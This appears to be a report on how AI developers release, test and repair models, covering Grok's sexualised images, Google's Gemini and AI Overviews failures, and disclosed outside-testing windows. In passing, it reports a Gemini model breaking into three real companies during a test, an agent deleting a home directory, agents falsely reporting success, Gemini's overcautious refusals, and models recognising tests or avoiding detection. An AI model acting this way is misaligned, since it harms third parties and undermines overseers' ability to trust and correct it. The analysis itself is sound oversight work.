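There are two main estimates of the volume. Conger and colleagues at The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women in 525,000 of Grok's posts and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the images from those nine days, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period as sexualised, and so estimated a total of about 3 million. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted anyone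 in underwear or swimwear, so the total could include a picture that a man requested of himself in swimming trunks.

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and errors in judging age would widen that range. Even the lower figures are very large by earlier standards. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material about real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

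Most of the harm came after the company knew about the problem. The newspaper's estimate works out to an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, Grok made about a million in the five days between the post about lapses and X's first restriction.

The repair was also incomplete. In the week after the second restriction, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its separate app and website also still let users make sexual images in private, where nobody outside the company could count them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against child abuse material, reported that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

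There is little public evidence that X or xAI had examined this risk beforehand. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. X had produced three annual reports, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also writes that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, citing internal documents described by The Washington Post.

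Regulators worked more slowly than X did. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nine months later, Ofcom still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate images people made in the separate Grok service, because the law only partly covers chatbots. But it had persuaded the company to block revealing images of real people there too, and later to block pornographic images for British users. These blocks may not be reliable. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

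The European Commission's investigation was also still open in December 2026, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, as saying that removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough".

This case gives little support to the argument that release is the best way to find harms, because tools for undressing people in photographs already existed and a tester could have tried the request on Grok in a minute. Publicity did help, since outsiders could count the images and X changed the feature within two weeks of the surge. But X could not take back copies people had already saved. The case also doesn't show that a longer testing window would have helped, because a window is useful only if the company looks for the harm and is willing to act on what it finds.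 X let the feature run for days after the problem became public. Vergnolle argues that the company removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

### Finding harms sooner

The harm from Grok was repaired slowly even though it was widely known. Harm to users in crisis was hard to see, and faster repair doesn't help until somebody reports the problem.

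Incident databases gather reports about many companies' AI systems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to find incidents in the news and lists more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors and has more than 1,600 reports. Both draw heavily on already published accounts of harm, so they are more useful for comparing known problems than for giving the first warning. Researchers can look for harms directly, but only if they can get the data. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised images on the platform.

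Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, tried to find AI harms in what people post online, before journalists or officials take them up. They collected 5.7 million posts, covering 18 months, from 1,000 Reddit forums chosen for having many posts about AI harms. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, picked out about 575,000 posts that seemed to concern a harm, summarised each one and listed the specific problems in it, such as leaked access keys or excessive agreement with users. It then merged similar problems until about 43,000 remained, sorted the 20,000 most common into 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones, and assigned every post to the categories that fitted. The computing cost about $3,500, so a company or regulator could afford to repeat it often.

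Without a list of harms to look for, the model found some that are missing from an expert list compiled at MIT, including the unfair treatment of delivery workers by the software that sets their pay and the grief of people who lose an AI companion. The surges of grief appeared within days of the product changes that caused them. Posts about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026. In one, a user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

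It is less clear that the method would give early warning of an unfamiliar harm. Rowe and colleagues analysed all 18 months of posts afterwards and matched the surges to events that were already public. They showed that complaints reach Reddit quickly, but a developer reading them at the time might not have recognised what they meant. Almost half of the posts expressed general frustration with AI products, so a developer could easily miss the ones about a new danger.

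The researchers tested the filter by checking 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Fifteen of the accepted posts were not about an AI harm, which suggests that about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts don't belong in the collection. One of the rejected posts was about a harm, so they report that the filter catches 97% of such posts. But the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it accepted. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts was about a harm, the filter missed about 100,000 and caught only about 80%. Both percentages are very uncertain because they depend on a single wrongly rejected post.

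Like OpenAI's search for worsening moods, searching Reddit posts is best at finding harms that upset the user, and it is much weaker at finding the rare and severe harms that most worry opponents of fast release. Reddit's users mostly write about things that happened to them personally, and too few posts concerned weapons development to form a separate category. Some victims don't know that anything has gone wrong, which can happen when an agent reports success after failing at a task, as several users described. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general public. Rowe and colleagues add that readers should not take their work as an endorsement of ever-faster deployment.

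### Preparing to restrict a model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) made an early proposal for repairing harms faster. It argued that developers should be able to restrict a model quickly after release, with options between doing nothing and switching it off. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove or filter some of its abilities, forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes ones, or shut it down. It can also combine these measures. A filter on outputs might suit a model that gives out designs for dangerous chemicals, while a limit on frequency would slow someone mass-producing misinformation.

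When X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, the number of images fell significantly, but anyone who paid could still use it to undress people in images, as Futurism pointed out. X later blocked Grok's public account from generating revealing images of real people, which addressed the harm more directly.

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their procedure from cybersecurity. A developer prepares by deciding what would trigger a restriction, who may order it and what customers will use instead. It then monitors the model, restricts it when necessary, and afterwards repairs it and reviews what went wrong. Preparation accounts for most of the time saved. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because it still had a working version and a way to switch back.

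An invented example illustrates the procedure. A company raises the number of requests its customers may send each hour, and customers use the extra requests to build popular agents that can work for much longer. Journalists then discover that a political group is using the agents to destabilise the government of a small country. The company learns of the harm from the press, even though it is well prepared. Its security team has a plan for such a case and restores the old limit, except for approved customers such as emergency services. The company informs its other customers and the authorities, adds safeguards, and lifts the limit several months later.

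O'Brien and colleagues expected that models would be harder to restrict once customers depended on them, as the protests over GPT-4o in 2025 later showed. A company that restricts its model may also lose income, face lawsuits, damage its reputation or lose customers to a less careful competitor. They recommend that developers write contracts that allow them to restrict access, and that companies and governments agree on a common approach so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage. A developer that has published a model's weights can't enforce most of these restrictions, however quickly somebody reports the harm.

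## Google's releases and what they taught

Before 2023, Google was slow to release chatbots to the public. It announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google responded with its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Google has moved much faster since then, and its products can bring a new model to a very large number of people at once. Bard, now called the Gemini app, had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026).

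### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024 Google added image generation to Gemini, including images of people. About three weeks later, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. They also complained that it seemed to refuse to draw white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. The pictures spread widely within a week, and that Thursday Google stopped Gemini from making images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

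Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to avoid the faults of earlier image generators, such as producing violent or sexual pictures or pictures of real people. It also wanted the feature to show people of various ethnicities when a user asked for, say, football players. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a mix of people was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests.

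Raghavan gave no error rate and didn't describe any tests that Google had run before the launch. But the first fault would have been easy to find. Even if only one historical request in ten had gone wrong, a tester who tried 30 would have had about a 95% chance of seeing a failure. And since Google had deliberately tuned the model to vary the people it showed, the obvious next test was to request a particular kind of person. It's less clear whether testers could have seen the second fault, excessive caution, before the launch, because Raghavan wrote that it developed "over time".

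Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the results were unacceptable. In a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024), he promised "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", among other changes. Google had learned of the failure from its users, and much of its remedy was to test more before launching.

Google switched the feature off within days but took six months to repair it. Gemini began making images of people again at the end of August, at first only for paying users and only in English, according to 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gems and Imagen 3, with people generation* (2024). Google said it had improved its test sets and carried out red-teaming, and would use feedback from these early users before offering the feature more widely. It also ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable people and any images of children, the kinds of image that later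 caused the most harm on Grok.

### AI Overviews

AI Overviews, the summaries a language model writes for Google's search results, had a much longer trial. According to PPC Land, Google introduced them in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment and launched them for everyone in the United States a year later. Liz Reid, the head of Search, said they would reach hundreds of millions of people by the following week, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*.

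Within days, users were sharing absurd answers. One overview recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Another answered "How many rocks should I eat?" with material from a satirical article.

Google published its account, *AI Overviews*, about two weeks after the launch. Before launching, it had red-teamed the feature, evaluated it on samples of typical searches, and tested it on a share of real search traffic. But it argued that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature" and making many searches that nobody had made before. Some people were also typing nonsense, apparently to provoke errors.

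The errors had a different cause from most chatbots' mistakes. Google had connected the model to its search rankings and designed it to show only information that top web results support. The company said the model therefore rarely invents facts, but can misread a question or a web page, or find very little good material. Hardly any serious pages discuss how many rocks to eat, and the overview linked to a copy of the satirical article on the website of a geological software company. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum.

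Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and user posts, stopped showing overviews for some kinds of search where they hadn't helped, and added further restrictions for health searches. Google aimed these changes at whole groups of searches, including ones it had not yet seen, so they covered more than blocking individual answers would have.

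Google also reported that overviews had violated its content policies, which cover harmful and obscene material, among other things, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries where they appeared. This figure isn't an error rate, because an overview can be wrong without violating a policy. It also counts each unique query only once, however many people type it, so thousands of people could see a harmful answer to a popular search and the figure would barely change. If overviews appeared on a billion different queries a day, a rate of one in 7 million would still mean about 140 violations daily. On accuracy, Google said only that overviews did about as well as featured snippets, an older feature that shows extracts from web pages, and it gave no percentage for either.

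The question about rocks is good evidence for Google's claim about the limits of testing. Practically nobody had searched for it before the screenshots spread, so tests based on typical or past searches would probably have missed it. But testers could have started from known satirical articles and asked the questions those articles jokingly answer. The pizza case is weaker evidence, because trouble with cheese is a fairly ordinary reason to search, and testers already knew that forums contain jokes.

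A year of use by volunteers had also failed to prevent these errors. Google's account doesn't mention whether the volunteers had reported similar ones, so it is unclear whether the trial missed the problem or Google failed to act on it. People who set out to provoke mistakes found some of the errors after the launch. Google could have invited many more such people to the trial before it released the feature to hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

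### Gemini 2.5 Pro and "experimental" releases

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said such releases were meant to gather feedback before a full launch. This practice applies iterative deployment to versions of a single model.

Critics objected that Google had promised to publish information about its models' risks. It had made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 and signed a code of conduct that October. Fortune (2025) reported that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to be open about its risk assessments. Google replied that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro internally before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". It first said so on 2 April, and a week later it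 still had not published a model card.

By 17 April, about three weeks after the release, Google had published a six-page card. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Other experts complained that it left out important safety results, according to Gülen (2025) in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate". Google promised a fuller technical report once the final version was ready, and later published it as *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

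The safety results were mostly reassuring when they came out. Google concluded that the model had not reached the company's critical capability levels for acting autonomously or for the kind of reasoning needed to deceive its overseers, according to the AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT. A critical capability level is a point at which a model could cause severe harm unless its developer adds protections. So the missing card probably didn't conceal a grave danger, but people who used the model in those three weeks had to take Google's word for that.

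The dispute returned in August 2025, when British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, of a breach of trust. PauseAI, the campaign group that organised their open letter, set out the case in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google told Fortune that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its commitments, including those made in Seoul. It added that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, check its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google didn't date the checks in that answer, so it doesn't establish whether the institute had tested the model before the public could use it.

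Doshi's argument justifies an early release better than it justifies a late model card. Google said it had already finished its pre-release tests, so it could have published the results on the first day and gathered just as much feedback. Outsiders who knew what Google had tested could also have looked for problems elsewhere. The best reason for waiting is that an experimental model changes quickly, so a report on it is soon out of date. By early May, Google had released another version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google handled this in its revised card by putting dates on the two versions, which it could have done from the start.

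A model can also keep the "experimental" label indefinitely. Gemini 2.0 Pro never lost the label, and Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has no card for the model. If a company owes the public a report only at full launch, it never has to publish one for a model it replaces before then.

### Fuller reports and restricted access

Google published much more about Gemini 3 Pro. It released the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) in November 2025, the same month as the model, and wrote that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones. A separate report covered severe risks under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for detecting and handling dangerous capabilities. Google first published these rules in May 2024, and by April 2026 the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had reached version 3.1.

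In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google acknowledged that its estimates of the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were "highly uncertain", because there is so little past experience to base them on. thezvi complained that Google hadn't named the outside testers, so readers couldn't judge their competence or ask them to confirm what Google had reported.

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. It reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, which serves as an early warning, but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google had planned to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro next but dropped it and released Gemini 4 Argon instead, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Engadget gives no reason for the change, and Google DeepMind's list of model cards has none for 3.5 Pro, so the change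 is not evidence that Google held the model back for safety.

Google handled Argon differently from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it announced the model on 30 September 2026, it gave access only to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that these defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity work. Attackers could use the model's ability to find flaws to break into software, so Google had a clear reason to give defenders access first.

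Google said it would adjust the model's safeguards with feedback from early testers, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, and it was taking part in a voluntary process that gives the United States government access to models before their release. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that, before opening the model more widely, Google planned to improve its protections against misuse and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), its monitoring for behaviour its developers didn't intend, and the sealed environments in which the model runs.

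Google widened access to Argon on 13 October, 13 days after the announcement. Developers could pay to use it in their own products, and subscribers to Google's paid plans could use it in the Gemini app and in Search. Free users still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. A $20 monthly subscription is a low barrier, so this was close to a full release. Thirteen days is enough time for testers to find frequent faults and for Google to adjust its filters, but too short to reveal harms that build up over months, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

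This time Google published a 14-page model card and the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers outside testing, monitoring after launch and the possibility that the model recognises tests or deliberately does badly on them. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi welcomed the length but found the report frustrating because it often gave scores without enough explanation to show what they meant. He also accused Google of comparing Argon with whichever older model made it look better. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of its capability thresholds. thezvi noted that Argon recognised tests much more often than its predecessors, with mixed evidence on how far this affected the results. If a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, a longer report on the same tests won't solve the problem.

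According to the programmer Simon Willison, Google has since added models named Hydrogen, Carbon and Neon to the Gemini 4 series. It had already been updating its smaller Flash models quickly. Google DeepMind's list dates the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, about three weeks apart. These dates show each card's latest update, so the releases may have been spaced a little differently. At that pace, Google can correct a fault before the next model comes out if users notice it immediately, as they did with the images and the overviews. If a harm takes two months to surface, two or three successors may already be in use, possibly with the same fault.

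### Three companies entered during a test

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking skills. The public found out in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it and Google confirmed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, ran the test. It had asked Gemini to retrieve information from the systems of fictional companies, but had accidentally left the model connected to the internet. One fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to get into the real company's service. In the other two cases, it found login details in public collections of files on the web and used them to enter protected systems. Gemini stopped by itself all three times. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies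 During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, who said the model had believed the sites were part of the exercise. She also said Google had made sure the three companies knew.

Irregular told the affected AI developers about the problem in late July, about two months after the break-ins, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said nothing publicly for about seven more weeks. It explained that it had seen no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, and it did not regard the behaviour as a sign that the model was acting against its training.

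That explanation is only partly convincing. Gemini did stop, and the companies that needed to secure their systems heard about it directly. But Gemini stopped only after it had got in, and the test environment had failed to contain it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been involved in similar incidents during Irregular's tests. Together, the incidents showed that Irregular, a firm several developers relied on, had a faulty way of testing, though each developer might have seen its own incident as an isolated accident. Outside researchers, regulators and anyone else running such tests could have used that information in July.

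The intrusion came from a test, as in the attack on Hugging Face, so withholding the model from the public would not have protected the three companies. Protecting them required a properly sealed test environment, and other possible targets needed to be told promptly.

### What Google knew and the public did not

The two failures of 2024 showed the public that tuning a model against one kind of bias can produce a different fault, and that a model connected to a search engine can repeat a joke as advice. Other developers could test their own models for both problems without inside access to Google.

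The public could not find out how common the failures were, because only Google had the full record of what people had asked and what its systems had answered. Google never published an error rate for the images, and for the overviews it chose a figure that left out most kinds of mistake. Many of the screenshots people shared were fake, so even the examples were unreliable. Google said it had never shown the overviews that people were sharing about smoking during pregnancy, leaving dogs in cars, and depression. It was probably right, but outsiders had no independent record to check.

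More time would have helped most with the images, where an afternoon of testing historical requests would probably have exposed the first fault. It would have helped least with AI Overviews, since a year's trial had not been enough. Slower releases would not have given the public the information Google withheld. For that, Google would have had to publish its test results on the day it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, give an error rate for AI Overviews that counted wrong answers, and disclose the break-ins when it learned of them.

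## How much examination happens before and after release

Google said outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it didn't say when or for how long. Developers often leave this out, so nobody can add up all the examination that frontier models receive. One can count the days some outside evaluators had with a model, the papers researchers published, and the monitoring developers describe, but each count misses a large part of the work.

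### Testing windows since GPT-4

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators had made public up to April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, but still advises readers to check the original sources.

The table has one entry for each model on that list and adds two more. The entry for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from METR's evaluation (2026). The entry for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The last column converts each period into weekdays. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology.

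| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Disclosed period | What the period covers | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Invited experts | About 7 months | Start of recruiting to release | Unknown |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Access to a February 2024 checkpoint | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Invited red-teamers | About 2.5 months | The part of a longer campaign before release | About 50 |
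| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work | About 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | The work, according to OpenAI and METR respectively | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | First access to release; the work took 3 weeks | 20 (work: 15) |
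| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days | First access to release, with an early checkpoint | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | The work | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | The testing | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Time for testing | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing of two checkpoints | 6 |
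| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Access included the final version | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None | No access before release | 0 |

The long periods at the top of the table cover whole campaigns with many testers, while the shorter ones from o1-preview onwards cover the time that a single organisation had. The table therefore doesn't show that testing fell from seven months to six days. OpenAI began to recruit experts for GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't state how long any of them could use the model. The red-teaming of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024, continuing for weeks after the launch.

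An evaluator may spend only part of its access period testing a model. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch, but indicated that its testing time was shorter, and it gave no formal assessment.

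This difference may explain some conflicting figures. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says in one place that evaluators had a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in another that they had less. Both could be right, because the British institute got access seven days before the launch and presumably had to finish before launch day. OpenAI's figure of 15 days for o3 would also agree with METR's three weeks if OpenAI was counting working days.

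METR may have done its week of testing on Claude 3.7 Sonnet after the model's release. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the report on that work to 4 April 2025, more than a month after the release. The sentence miclchen quotes from the report gives the length of the work but not its dates.

Evaluators also often test a model that differs from the one the public gets. Three of the entries in the table concern early or unfinished checkpoints. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. METR did have the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the model went first to a small group of partners, at the American government's request. The examination window for this model could therefore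 be counted as ending at either the partner release or the public release, which were weeks apart.

Developers also need time after testing to fix any problems found. Patricia Paskov, who works on standards at a research institute for AI evaluation, described a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Testing that ends just before release leaves no time for this cycle. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release, and shared its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before that model's release. The British institute's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 ended about four days before the launch. A developer can add a filter in a few days, but is unlikely to have time to retrain a model and have outsiders test it again.

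### Whether the windows have shrunk

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called this "reckless", and some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests on "near final" models.

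The disclosed testing periods support part of this report. Two months earlier, METR had seven days with GPT-4.5. But METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in the same month as the report, took about two or three weeks, so not every tester had only days. The six-month figure for GPT-4 also probably describes the whole testing campaign. OpenAI's reply is partly reasonable, since a company that automates its tests can run more of them in a week, but automation helps much less for outsiders who have to work out what to test.

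Following one evaluator at one developer is a fairer way to look for a trend. METR had 6 days with OpenAI's o1-preview, 7 days with GPT-4.5, around three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models went from 7 days to 8 days to 3 working days, and then to none for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR's time mostly rose and the institute's mostly fell, but four or five models in each series are too few to show much of a trend.

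The case of Mythos 5.1 is hard to interpret. Anthropic had let the institute test Mythos 5, and the institute had reported unauthorised actions by that model only weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out. Ticong could find no public explanation for the change. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, but it made Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model with more restrictions, generally available.

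In July 2026 some testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* doesn't name these testers or the models they tested, so readers can't match their accounts to the table. The testers may well be describing testing periods that no developer has disclosed.

Those undisclosed windows are the main obstacle to a firm answer, because there are many of them and the known cases aren't a random sample. Developers have more reason to publish long windows than short ones. Evaluators have reason to publicise short ones, but they depend on developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". The published average could therefore be too high or too low.

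METR reported how long it spent examining several models in 2025, but its report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't include this. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after that model's release. These dates don't show when testing began, so they can't be used to work out how long it took.

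### The standard of 20 business days

Two documents from 2025 give a figure for how long evaluators should have. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, is worded less strongly, stating that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially new systems. METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed to AEF-1, so some of the people who set the standard's figure would benefit from longer access.

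Since September 2024, the length of an evaluator's access has been disclosed in ten cases. In seven of them, the evaluator had six weekdays or fewer, less than a third of the standard of 20 business days. Only the GPT-5 evaluation met the standard, and only if the count runs from METR's first access to the day of release, but METR had only about 15 days of working time.

In the disclosed cases, outside evaluators commonly had a week when the standard was four, but this doesn't show that developers broke a rule. The Code dates from July 2025, after four of those ten releases. Both documents also allow for exceptions, and a developer could argue that Claude Opus 4.6, which followed Opus 4.5 by about ten weeks, was not a substantially new system. Another evaluator may have had 20 days with the same model without anyone disclosing it.

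Charnock and colleagues justify the longer period by saying that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. They also acknowledge that the longer period takes up the developer's staff time, may delay the release, and can make the results less relevant, because the model may change a good deal in 20 business days. An evaluator who starts four weeks before the launch will often start on an unfinished model. A developer could deal with this by giving early access for most of the work and a few more days with the final version.

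The number of days is a crude measure of how thoroughly a model is examined. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays the same, so more days mean more hours of expert work, but nobody publishes staff numbers alongside the length of the testing window. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model, with a usage limit that they reach before they have run a large test. Ten days on such a connection could yield less than three days without a limit.

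Evaluators also get different levels of access. Black-box access lets them only send prompts and read the answers, while white-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's inner workings, which can reveal abilities that no prompt brings out. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to black-box, but it included the model's raw written reasoning, a "railfree" version and answers to questions about OpenAI's internal practices. In some of what OpenAI describes as external testing, assessors review the company's own methods, or experts try the model and fill in a survey, and no one outside the company runs tests.

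### Examination without a release date

Some evaluators no longer think the weeks before a release are the right time to examine a model. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote in July 2026 that a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal tests. On this view, examining it four weeks before the public launch would still be too late. METR, writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, notes that a model can appear safer because it has learned to avoid detection. METR believes a traditional pre-release test can't rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

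Longer engagements of this kind began in 2026. METR carried out risk assessments from February to March and again from August to October. In September six companies signed a White House document in which, according to NPR, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. Transluce, a research non-profit, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models.

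Four months is more than four times the 20-day standard, but thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access falls well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports. Transluce can't publish its results on models OpenAI uses only internally.

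These engagements won't appear in a table of testing windows, because they don't lead up to the release of a particular model. If more examination moves into training and internal use, short windows before release will become a worse guide to how much outsiders examine. But OpenAI's agreements are still pilots, and the public can't yet judge what outsiders will find through them.

### What researchers publish

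Papers give a rough idea of which stage of a model's life researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers found most of them by searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they took those from the company's website and added more from OpenAI's.

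They then narrowed the collection to work on safety and reliability. A search for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing" removed about half of the papers, and the researchers used an OpenAI language model to select the relevant ones from the rest. This left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. A model sorted each paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. To avoid giving a company full credit for joint work, the researchers divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

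Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, both of which Strauss and colleagues regard mainly as work done before release. The companies became less interested in bias and gave low priority throughout to the risks of released products. Strauss and colleagues also found signs that companies and universities published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version that uses the same collection of papers.

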